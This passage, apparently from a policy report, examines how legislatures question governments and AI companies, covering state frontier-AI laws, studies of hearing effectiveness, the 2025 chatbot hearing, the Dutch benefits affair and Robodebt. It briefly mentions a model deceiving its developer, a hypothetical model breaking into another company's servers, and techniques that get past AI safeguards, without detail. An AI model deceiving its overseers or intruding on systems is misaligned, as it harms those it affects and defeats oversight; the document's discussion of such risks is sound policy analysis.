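California and New York apply these duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require such audits.

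SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Legislators might not otherwise know that these models exist.

The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. The ban covers more than official reports, so it could plausibly apply to a statement at a hearing. California's attorney general enforces it, so enforcement does not depend on the federal Justice Department, which might be friendly to the company.

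However, the definitions leave a large gap. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody, the incident might fit neither category and be left out of the official count.

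The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the emergency services office and the attorney general may share them with the legislature. From 2027, the emergency services office must also send legislators a yearly summary without company names. The summary could show a rise in incidents, but legislators would have to ask for the reports to find out which company was responsible.

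An auditor can check whether a company follows its published framework, which the company's own reports can't establish. As with financial audits, the reliability of these audits will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditor. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and developers may release several generations of models before then.

### Whether these bodies make questioning unnecessary

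One objection is that legislators should leave this work to specialists. A GAO investigator has months to prepare, while a member of Congress has five minutes to ask questions. Bonta's office got OpenAI to disclose a number of incidents, but the members who wrote to the company could not make it answer. Public questioning can also damage a case. In 1987, Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, immunity for his televised testimony. An appeals court later set aside his convictions because that testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

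The objection is right about finding facts. A committee will probably get a better count of incidents from an auditor's report or a regulator's file than from an executive's memory. It should also talk to prosecutors before offering anyone immunity.

But each of these bodies has a narrower job than a legislature. The FTC is investigating whether companies broke consumer protection law, and Bonta has to prove violations of California law. Neither has to decide whether a legal practice should become illegal, or whether SB 53 should cover a break-in that injures nobody. A company can also settle with a regulator without publicly explaining why it took a risk. Legislators can ask for that explanation, and a pending lawsuit does not by itself excuse a witness from answering. The Supreme Court settled this in 1929, when it upheld the conviction of the oil executive Harry Sinclair, who had refused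 to answer a Senate committee's questions partly because of lawsuits over the oil leases it was investigating.

The specialists often depend on legislators as well. GAO ran its test because Hassan asked for it, and California's emergency services office receives incident reports because the legislature passed SB 53. The specialists' work, in turn, helps legislators ask more specific questions. If a senator at the January hearing asks whether an AI company's safeguards work, the answer will probably be about layers of protection and constant improvement. After reading GAO's report, the senator can ask which of the techniques that worked in spring 2026 still work, and who outside the company has checked.

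## Following up after the questions

Suppose an AI company tells Senator Hassan's committee in January 2027 that two of GAO's techniques still get past its safeguards, and promises to block them by the end of March. The committee now knows about the gaps, but the company hasn't fixed them yet. Whether it keeps its promise may depend on whether anyone asks again in April.

### Six routes to a change

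A legislature can seldom order the change it wants on the spot. It has six main ways to bring one about.

- It can repeat the question. In 2016 a House subcommittee chair, Mark Meadows, told a health department official to come back with specific steps for reducing wrong payments before the next annual report, an exchange described by Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*. The British Procedure Committee can do the same with the education department, whose deadline for answering 85% of questions on time has just passed.
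- It can request documents, which let staff check a general answer against what people wrote at the time.
- It can publish a report with recommendations. A group of US senators did this after investigating the network that allocates donated organs, and a 2023 law adopted many of their proposals, according to the Niskanen Center's *Investigating the Investigators*.
- It can attach a condition to a budget or write a deadline into law.
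- It can create public pressure, so that delay costs a president votes or a company customers.
- It can rely on officials to correct a fault in advance because they expect a question about it.

The first five leave a public trace at least sometimes, but the sixth leaves almost none, so the total effect of questioning is hard to measure.

### Whether agencies repeat their faults

After failed Firestone tyres killed more than 100 people, Congress passed a law in 2000 that gave the US road safety agency new duties and deadlines. In January 2002 an inspector general criticised the agency's progress, and a House subcommittee held a hearing the next month. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein (2018) follows four of the criticisms.

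| Fault | Did members press the agency on it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No system for spotting defects from accident claims | Yes | First phase ready nine months later |
| No rule on tyre-pressure warnings | Yes | Still unfinished in September 2004 |
| Analysts did not review one another's recall decisions | No | The agency fixed it |
| Cost overruns | No | Still a problem in September 2004 |

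The hearing may not deserve credit for the apparent success in the first row, because the inspector general had made the same criticism a month earlier and the agency fixed the third fault without any pressure from members. Committees may choose faults that an agency would have corrected anyway, perhaps because newspapers are already writing about them, and the hearing then gets credit for changes that the coverage prompted. Committees may also choose the faults that are hardest to get fixed, which would make hearings look less useful than they are.

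Feinstein tried to solve this problem by comparing similar faults. He collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies made between 1991 and 2012 by inspectors general, the GAO and the editorial pages of two newspapers. For each one, he recorded whether Congress held a hearing on the subject within a year and whether the agency drew the same kind of criticism again in the year after that. He then paired each of the 5,202 faults that got a hearing with one from the same two-year Congress and subject area that did not. He also matched the pairs as closely as possible on nine other factors, including press attention and the political distance between the agency and the committee.

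Faults recurred in 33.3% of cases after a hearing and 40.9% without one, a difference of 7.6 percentage points, or a reduction of about 18.5%. About 236 faults a year got a hearing, so the two rates imply about 18 fewer repeats a year. Feinstein gives 47, which is hard to reconcile with these rates. For the most politically sensitive faults, the estimated reduction was smaller, at 14.6%, and could be due to chance.

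Matching can only account for factors that have been measured, and Feinstein acknowledges that he could not account for how much a fault mattered to donors or to an individual legislator. He also measures the presence of criticism, which is not quite the same as bad conduct. For example, an inspector general might move on to another subject after a hearing because Congress seems to be dealing with the matter. The study is decent evidence that hearings help, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

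Feinstein also found that committees avoid some hearings because the publicity could lead the full Congress to pass a law the committees oppose. A committee that wants light regulation of AI would have the same reason not to hold a hearing on a security incident.

### A newer test with money

Ban and Hill studied improper payments, an outcome that is easier to compare across agencies. These are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, such as unemployment benefit paid to a fraudster. Agencies estimate how much they lose this way by auditing a sample of payments, and both parties want the figure to fall. Ban and Hill compared agencies whose officials had testified about improper payments with those whose officials had not, using data from 2000 to 2021.

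In the main analysis, the share of improper payments fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each year after a hearing at the agency level, and by 0.17 points at the programme level. These reductions are small compared with the average programme's rate, which rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021. For the main federal highway programme, a fall of 0.2 points would save about $99 million and leave almost $600 million in improper payments.

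The size of the effect depends on the method. When Ban and Hill assumed a single lasting drop after a hearing, they estimated a fall of 1.5 points, which would be substantial. A third method, which avoids comparing agencies with others that Congress had already questioned, showed no clear effect. Earlier changes in an agency's payments did not predict whether Congress would call it to testify. This makes it less likely that committees picked agencies that were about to improve, though Ban and Hill don't rule that out.

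Reported improper payments rose in the year of the hearing, probably because agencies started looking harder for them. An AI company that begins checking all its logs after a hearing may likewise report more security incidents the next year, and the committee should not treat that increase as a failure.

Neither study covers private companies. But Feinstein suspects that hearings work largely because agencies fear new legislation, and an AI company can fear that too.

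### What British governments do with recommendations

In Britain, the government is expected to reply to each recommendation in a committee's report, normally within two months, which gives later questioners something definite to check. *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (Benton and Russell, 2013) traced recommendations that seven House of Commons committees made between 1997 and 2010. Governments accepted about 40% of the recommendations studied and implemented a similar share. About a third of the recommendations that called for large policy changes succeeded.

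These figures are higher than a cynic would expect, but they don't prove that the committees had influence, because a minister can easily accept a recommendation to do something the department had already planned. A committee can also raise its acceptance rate by asking for little, while one that asks for more may have most of its recommendations rejected and still change more. Labour governed with a Commons majority throughout the period, so a minority government might respond differently. Benton and Russell also interviewed people involved in the committees' work and concluded that counting recommendations misses much of the committees' influence.

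An AI company has no duty to reply to a British committee's report, so the committee has to address its recommendations to ministers and ask them what they have done about the company.

### Investigations and a president's popularity

Public pressure is easier to measure for presidents than for companies because pollsters regularly ask whether people approve of the president. In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) counted 3,507 congressional hearings on alleged misconduct in the executive branch between 1953 and 2006. They estimate that 20 days of such hearings in a month, compared with none, lower a president's approval by about 2.5 percentage points.

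Unpopular presidents also attract more investigations, so low approval could be the cause rather than the effect. To address this, Kriner and Schickler used the number of days Congress sat each month. More sitting days lead to more hearings but should not by themselves make a president less popular. That assumption is plausible but not certain, since a sitting Congress also fights with the president over bills.

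They backed up the result with an experiment on 1,167 Americans in 2011. Everyone read a news story about new environmental rules under President Obama. Among people who read nothing more, 48% approved of his work. Approval was 8 points lower among those told that a Democratic Senate committee was investigating whether his administration had abused its powers, and 5.5 points lower among those told it was a Republican House committee, though the evidence for the second drop was weaker. When the same accusation came from "some political observers", approval barely changed, at 47%. The participants were young and came from an online work site, so the effects may differ in size across the whole country. But the comparison suggests that a committee investigation can make people take seriously an accusation they would otherwise ignore.

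Another 9,761 oversight hearings that contained no specific allegation of misconduct had no detectable effect on approval. A calm hearing on how AI companies design their tests will therefore probably not create much public pressure, even if it produces better information. The study also does not show that presidents changed their policies because their approval fell.

### Corrections nobody sees

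Some officials correct a problem because they fear having to explain it to a committee. Benton and Russell describe this fear as one of the ways British committees influence government, and Kriner and Schickler note that presidents may change course to avoid an investigation. Ban and Hill measured only the additional effect of holding a hearing, because the agencies they studied already knew Congress could call them at any time.

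An effective committee can look useless if agencies fix problems before it holds a hearing. For example, if an agency has ten faults, it might quietly fix nine because it fears the committee. If the committee then holds a hearing on the tenth, which is the hardest to fix, and nothing changes, a study of hearings would record one failed attempt and miss the nine fixes.

A committee with nothing to show can also use the argument as an excuse, so the argument needs evidence. A dated memo showing that managers changed a decision because they expected questions would be good evidence. A change that a company announces just before a hearing is weaker evidence, because the company may have planned the change long before and only timed the announcement to the hearing.

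### Parents, chatbots and the Senate

The Senate hearing on chatbots and children on 16 September 2025 shows how hard it is to separate these effects in a single case. Three parents told a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, how AI chatbots had harmed their children, two of whom had died by suicide. One mother had not spoken publicly before, so the hearing added to the public record. It added much less about what the companies had known, because executives from Meta and other companies had declined to appear, Lima-Strong reports.

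On 18 September, Senator Hawley asked Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap to provide their communications about chatbot policies by 17 October (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Hawley (2025) also offered Meta a confidentiality agreement for sensitive material. His requests were only oversight letters, and he could not issue a subpoena alone. Another Republican chair, Bill Cassidy of the Senate health committee, sent OpenAI numbered questions due on 15 October. Cassidy (2025) first asked whether the company had any age-verification tools in place before people could use ChatGPT, a question that is hard to answer vaguely.

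There seems to be no full public account of what the five companies sent Hawley. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the subcommittee holds useful documents under confidentiality agreements or received nothing of value. The subcommittee could have cleared this up without revealing secrets by publishing which companies replied, when they did so, and which requests remained open.

The companies changed their products, but they were under pressure from several sources. Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), a preview of the hearing, describes some of that pressure. The order of events helps show what caused the changes.

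| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A mother who later testified sues Character.AI over her son's death |
| June 2025 | Utah sues Snap over its chatbot |
| August 2025 | Reuters reports that Meta's internal rules allowed "sensual" chats with children; Hawley opens an investigation of Meta; parents who later testified sue OpenAI |
| September 2025, before the hearing | The FTC demands information from seven chatbot providers; California's legislature passes a chatbot bill |
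| Week of the hearing | OpenAI announces new safety features for teenagers |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs the bill |
| 28 October 2025 | Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduce the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |

The hearing mattered least in Meta's case. The company had already removed the disputed passages from its rules, blaming them on "erroneous and inconsistent" notes, according to Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*. Reuters deserves most of the credit for the removal, and its report also prompted Hawley's investigation.

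Semafor links OpenAI's new features to the family's lawsuit and suggests that companies were also trying to avoid federal regulation. The upcoming hearing may well have influenced the date of the announcement, but it probably wasn't the main reason for the features, since OpenAI had promised parental controls two weeks earlier.

Character.AI is the company most likely to have changed because of the hearing. Its change was the most drastic of the three, and it came six weeks after the hearing and one day after the senators introduced their bill. But the company was also facing lawsuits and the FTC's inquiry, and it cited news reports and questions from regulators. We can't know whether the lawsuits alone would have been enough.

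### The laws that followed

The hearing did not lead to California's law, which the state's legislators had already passed. Other states continued to legislate. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced by state legislators by August, and fears a patchwork of rules that burdens companies without protecting children.

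Congress moved more slowly. At the hearing, Blumenthal suggested adding chatbot protections to the Kids Online Safety Act, an older bill, or passing them separately. Senators kept writing new bills. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes one from June 2026, and News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) covers another from July.

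The House passed a children's online safety package on 29 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). It was one of four proposals the committee advanced that day, which together covered addictive design and AI chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Almost 11 months after the parents testified, the two chambers had still not agreed on a law.

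The hearing's clearest result was the GUARD Act, whose two sponsors had both taken part in the hearing. They might have introduced the bill anyway, because Hawley was already investigating Meta, but the hearing gave them sworn accounts of harm that they could use to persuade colleagues.

### Four hearings in a week

Congress held at least four hearings on AI that month, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). It dates all four to the week of 22 September, although the chatbot hearing took place on the 16th. The other three were in the House, on whether federal law should override state AI laws, on AI and the economy, and on letting financial firms experiment with AI under supervision.

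Darrell Issa, who chaired the hearing on state laws, called it "perhaps the last" before members turned to a bill. The hearing did not stop New York and Illinois from enacting frontier AI laws afterwards. Bills on other subjects advanced without becoming law. In June 2026, for instance, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would make online platforms remove unauthorised AI deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

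It would be unfair to expect a law from every hearing, since some are held to help members understand a subject and Congress takes years to pass many bills. But the number of hearings is a poor measure of results. One subcommittee that goes back to the same witnesses three times will probably find out more than four that each question witnesses once.

### A record for follow-up

Following up requires someone to keep track of what is still missing. The Commons committee system is not set up to learn from the impact of individual committees, according to the Institute for Government's *Select Committees under Scrutiny*. In 2020, the Commons health committee tried to improve on this by commissioning a panel of independent experts to judge the government's progress on its promises (Peckham, Dacre and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the Scrutiny Role of Select Committees*). Outside experts are useful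 because members of the governing party may not want to give their own ministers poor ratings.

Most committees could start with a table. The one below uses exchanges from Westminster and Washington, with suggested next steps.

| Question | Answer | Gap | Deadline | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will the education department answer 85% of MPs' questions on time? | By the end of November 2026 | The November figure | Mid-December 2026 | Recall the minister if the figure is below 85% |
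| Which measures does OpenAI use for false statements by its models? | The problem is getting much better | The name of a test and the last two scores | Two weeks from a new letter | Ask a committee chair to sign the letter |
| When will standard tests for national security risks exist? | Ideally within a year of June 2025 | Which tests exist, and who designed them | Already passed | Ask Anthropic for a list and check it with the government's testers |
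| What do five companies' internal documents say about chatbots and children? | No full public account | Who replied, and what they withheld | 17 October 2025 | Publish the status of each request, then consider a subpoena vote |

Staff should take the most care with the gap column. If they write only "unsatisfactory answer", the next reader won't know what to ask for. A named test or a missing date can go straight into the next letter, like those legislators sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. Staff should also write down in advance what would close the entry, so that the committee doesn't keep changing its demands after the company has met them.

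Each entry needs a named staff member, and the record has to remain usable after that person leaves. Senate committees get new chairs in January 2027, when the majority changes. Hawley's successor should be able to see on the first day which of the five companies answered him and which still owe the subcommittee documents from 2025.

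## Questioning governments about their own algorithms and AI

Some questions stay open for much longer than Hawley's. For years, the Dutch and Australian governments wrongly demanded money from people who had claimed benefits, and automated systems helped them do it on a large scale. Members of both parliaments asked about this early and kept asking. Later inquiries opened the departments' files, so we can compare what ministers told legislators with what their officials knew.

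### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. If it found an error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the fee, it reclaimed the whole year's allowance, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives. A self-learning computer model helped decide whose claims staff would check. One of its several dozen indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch data protection authority later found the use of this indicator discriminatory.

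In 2014 the Dutch tax office stopped paying childcare allowance to about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of them, complained to the tax office and then to the National Ombudsman, and in 2017 she took the case to Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat MP. He kept pressing the government after his party joined the governing coalition that October, which is unusual for a coalition MP.

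The Ombudsman reported in August 2017 that the tax office had treated the families unfairly and should compensate them. Omtzigt asked whether the decision had caused any parents serious and unnecessary harm, and if so, how many. On 15 September the junior finance minister, Eric Wiebes, replied, "There is no evidence of that." Wiebes called this answer idiotic when he testified under oath three years later.

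The tax office did have evidence. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its legal specialists, wrote a memo telling managers that the office had acted reprehensibly and should offer compensation. The managers discussed the memo the next day, rejected her advice and did not tell Wiebes about it. Omtzigt had asked a good question, but Wiebes lacked part of the answer. Even so, the Ombudsman's report alone should have stopped him from sending that reply.

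Omtzigt kept asking questions after Menno Snel succeeded Wiebes. *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Omtzigt and Snel, 2018) contains his questions and Snel's answers about a news report that the tax office was still withholding papers in court cases. In February 2019, Omtzigt asked why Snel had not told the House about letters from the children's ombudsman, and Snel confirmed that there had been two (Omtzigt and Snel, 2019).

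Officials later told Snel that several answers to the House had been wrong. They listed the errors in an internal factsheet, *Informeren Kamer* ("Informing the House"). The government had repeatedly dated the warnings that set off the investigation to 2013 instead of 2011. In reply to Omtzigt's questions of July 2013, it had also said that it could not break down its figures by nationality, although it could.

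The first largely true answer came in June 2019. Reporters from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws had sent the tax office questions, and officials rechecked the files. On 4 June the officials told Snel that the office had wrongly treated the families as potential fraudsters. A week later, almost 21 months after Wiebes's answer, Snel admitted to the House that much had gone wrong.

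In July 2019 Omtzigt sent 25 more questions, remarking that it had taken about ten rounds to get this far. In reply, Snel confirmed that visits to 16 childminders had produced no evidence of fraud, and that the tax office had concluded in 2015 that it had no case against the agency. He also accepted that questions from the House had helped expose the mistake about the year. But he refused to hand over two drafts of the document that had started the investigation, because the cabinet did not open papers written for internal discussion to political debate.

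The prime minister, Mark Rutte, later defended that policy to the inquiry, arguing that officials and ministers must be able to exchange papers freely until they have taken a decision. This is a reasonable argument for protecting a decision still under discussion, but both drafts dated from October 2013.

Omtzigt also asked whether similar things had gone wrong in other investigations. Snel replied in July that he had no concrete indications of this and was waiting for an audit. The inquiry found that he had been receiving indications since the spring. In August his officials told him that the other investigations had affected 8,000 to 10,000 parents, though they did not yet know how many the office had treated unlawfully. His July answer was therefore not plainly false, but it gave the House little idea of the possible scale.

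MPs had a more direct effect when they demanded action. On 4 November 2019, Omtzigt and two MPs from other parties proposed a motion to stop collecting money from parents in these cases. During the debate, Snel agreed to suspend collection in every benefits case. He resigned in December and later testified that he had needed the pressure from the House.

### What the Dutch inquiry got under oath

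The House set up its inquiry in July 2020 and questioned ministers and senior officials under oath for two weeks that November. The committee still struggled to get documents. The finance ministry delivered six folders by the 1 September deadline, another 24 over the following month and a last batch on 10 November, days before the hearings. In July the committee had explicitly demanded papers with the minister's handwritten comments. It did not receive them until officials handed them over informally after a freedom of information request.

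The ministry sent the House Palmen's memo on 20 October 2020, at Omtzigt's request, but left out the most important passages. The committee demanded its own copy. The ministry sent the House the full text on 4 December, only after those passages had been read out at a public hearing. Palmen had written the memo nearly four years earlier.

The committee reported on 17 December that officials had supplied information to achieve a particular legal or political outcome. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021 to show that it took responsibility, although Rutte stayed on as caretaker until an election (DutchNews, 2021). The use of nationality in risk profiles was outside the inquiry's terms of reference, so the inquiry revealed much more about the ministers than about the algorithm. A second parliamentary inquiry examined fraud policy more widely and reported in 2024 that the authorities had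 been "blind to people, blind to justice" (*Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, DutchNews, 2024).

Nobody has an exact count of the victims. Between 2012 and 2019 the tax office labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, which denied them a repayment plan they could afford. A random check suggested that 94% of these labels were unjustified by later standards, or roughly 23,500 to 33,000 people if the check was representative. The number of parents compensated isn't a better estimate, because sources cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) say the finance ministry paid at least 20,000 who were not really victims.

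### Robodebt and the averaging error

Australia's Robodebt scheme rested on a much simpler mistake. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had a yearly figure. The welfare agency divided that figure by 26 and compared the result with what each person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no income. Her income for the year is 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, which averages 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight. The system calculates that she failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

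If her benefit fell, under a simplified rule, by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the system would calculate that the agency had overpaid her by 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400 a fortnight. It would demand 13 × 400 = A$5,200 for 13 fortnights, although she owed nothing. She would then have to prove the figure wrong, possibly with payslips that were several years old. The Conversation pointed out that students were particularly likely to have this problem because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

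Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that using averages in this way might be unlawful. The cabinet approved the scheme in March 2015 based on a proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the affair.

### The Senate's two inquiries

The Australian Senate began its first inquiry into robo-debt in early 2017, after months of press criticism. Senators could not get an error rate. The department maintained that asking people to respond to its assessments was not an error but "how the system is designed to work", according to The Register's *Oz senate committee says 'robo-debt' program was 'set up to fail'* (2017). The department had avoided the question by redefining "error", but senators could have got round this by asking how many people who received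 a letter owed less than it suggested, or nothing.

The committee understood the flaw anyway. In June 2017 it recommended that the government reassess every debt based on income averaging, one of 21 recommendations (The New Daily, 2017). The government kept averaging incomes for more than two years afterward.

An independent review is a weak check on a department if the reviewer has to rely on that department to choose the documents. Ministers could cite an April 2017 report in which the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the social services department, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Officials had told the Ombudsman that the 2014 legal advice concerned a different version of the scheme, and they withheld the instructions to the lawyers that would have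 shown this was false.

A second Senate inquiry asked for the relevant documents, including the government's legal advice and an Executive Minute, a briefing for the minister that the Ombudsman had cited. The government claimed public interest immunity over both, as InDaily's *Senate call for independent review into Centrelink robo-debt* (2020) reported. The minister said this was because disclosure could harm the government's position in court, according to the Australian Senate's *Additional Comments from Opposition senators*.

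According to the Australian Senate, the committee rejected the claim, and the Senate adopted its recommendation to order answers to all the outstanding questions. Ministers still refused. InnovationAus' *Govt keeps robodebt advice secret* quotes the Greens senator Rachel Siewert, who called this "government interest immunity". The government had settled a class action by victims in 2020, which should have weakened the argument about court cases. But it withheld the papers for a fifth time while nearly 10,000 people were waiting for refunds, Sadler reports in *‘Cruel indifference’: Govt blocks release of robodebt information for a fifth time*.

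The scheme ended mainly because of legal action. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. That November, while a test case was before the Federal Court, the government stopped relying on averages alone, and it later promised refunds. According to a summary of the Senate committee's final report, *Accountability and justice*, the scheme raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against roughly 433,000 people. The report's only recommendation, in May 2022, was a royal commission.

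### What the Royal Commission obtained

Labor won the election in May 2022 and in August set up a royal commission, an independent inquiry with legal powers to compel evidence. The commission issued 180 notices to produce documents and 200 to give information, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

The commission obtained the 2014 legal advice that the government had refused to give senators, along with the instructions given to the lawyers. By comparing the two, it showed that the lawyers had been asked about essentially the scheme that went ahead. It also obtained a February 2015 briefing to Scott Morrison, then social services minister, and the papers that went to cabinet.

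The senators had been requesting the legal advice for years, but the commissioner had stronger powers in practice. Because of an election, the government that had to comply was also no longer defending its own decisions. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that she asked better questions than the senators.

The commission's evidence led to findings of serious corrupt conduct against Wilson and another official, Mark Withnell, but to no prosecutions based on those findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which made the findings in March 2026, cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison. It did not refer either official to prosecutors because key admissions they had made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

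### How long the answers took

| | Dutch benefits affair | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament first asked | 2013 about nationality; 2017 about harm to parents | Early 2017 |
| It got a true answer | June 2019 about one group of families; 2020 about what officials had known | November 2019 about averaging; 2022–23 about the legal advice |
| What produced it | A lawyer, the Ombudsman, reporters and repeated questions, then a sworn inquiry | Court cases, then a royal commission |
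| People harmed | Probably tens of thousands | About 433,000 |

The last row covers each affair as a whole, including people harmed before anyone in parliament had asked.

Dutch MPs eventually passed three of the four tests of meaningful oversight. They obtained new facts, checked them against documents and got Snel to stop collecting the money. They failed the test of timing, because some families had been in debt since 2014 or earlier. The Australian committee did better on timing, because in June 2017 it knew enough to recommend reassessing the debts. It failed because nobody with the power to act did so. Most of the harm might have been avoided if ministers had listened.

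Dutch MPs and Australian senators also faced different obstacles. The MPs could not ask for Palmen's memo in 2017 because they did not know it existed, so they needed a whistleblower or an ombudsman with access to the files. The senators could name the document they wanted but could not make the government hand it over.

### The June 2026 suspension

Governments now also make decisions about frontier AI that legislators find hard to examine. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

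Five Democratic senators described these events in a letter of 3 August to six senior officials (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The department had acted on a national security concern that it did not disclose. By later accounts, the concern was about a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. The senators accepted that the concern might have been real but objected to what they called a "black-box" process. They warned that customers and allies would turn to Chinese models if they could lose American ones without notice.

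The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers within 30 days of receipt. They asked which standards and legal powers the administration uses, which officials decide, how a company can appeal, and whether officials had informally pressed companies to change their models. They requested an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, which makes it harder for the administration to withhold everything because one detail is secret.

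But most of the questions are about policy, and an official could answer them by describing good intentions. The first, for example, is about the standards the administration "uses, or intends to use". The nine questions don't include a request for the June order itself or the finding behind it. Two narrower questions would have been harder to evade: "On what date did the department receive the finding, and from whom?" and "Before 12 June, did anyone ask Anthropic whether it could check its users' nationality?" The answer to the second would show whether officials knew that their order would shut the models down worldwide.

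The letter also went to six people, so each could wait for another to reply. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* (2026) reports that none of their offices immediately responded to a request for comment, but this is weak evidence of how they would respond to the senators.

The questions came five weeks after the department lifted the restrictions, too late to affect the June decision, but they could still affect the next one. The senators' party takes over the Senate's committees in January 2027. A chair could then demand the order, the finding and the messages exchanged during the 18 days of negotiation, so that the committee could compare the department's account with Anthropic's.

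### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had already clashed with the Pentagon. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. On 26 February 2026 Representative Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, issued a statement urging the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to withdraw his demands and warning that "Congress is watching" (Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee, *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic Over Mass Surveillance*, 2026). She did not use the statement to ask Hegseth a question or request a document, so it could not obtain new information.

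Court cases have put more of the government's reasoning on the record. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

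Members of Congress can test the government's argument with specific questions. They could ask Hegseth whether Anthropic ever altered or disabled a model while the military was using it, and if so, when. They could also ask which companies' models the Pentagon uses now, and whether those companies can alter them too. If so, he would have to explain why that ability is a risk with Anthropic but acceptable with other suppliers. There may be a good reason, perhaps in the contract terms, but members would need to see those terms to judge it.

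### When the minister has to ask a supplier

Legislators usually know less than the ministers they question. When a department buys a frontier model, the minister also knows less about it than the company that developed it. The minister can say what the department pays and what staff are supposed to use the model for, but perhaps only the company knows how it trained the model, what went wrong in testing or what changed in the last update.

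The Dutch affair shows how poorly information can flow even within one government. Wiebes and his predecessor complained that a "layer of loam" between ministers and the tax office kept bad news from reaching them. When an outside supplier is involved, ministers also depend on a company to report problems that could endanger its contract.

In Britain's Post Office scandal, which involved accounting software rather than AI, MPs spent years questioning ministers who relied for information on the state-owned Post Office. The Post Office relied in turn on Fujitsu, which supplied the software, called Horizon. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran Post Office branches, many of them on the basis of Horizon's figures. Before a Commons committee hearing in February 2015, the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, emailed colleagues to ask whether anyone could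 get into the system remotely, and said she hoped the true answer was no. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch data remotely.

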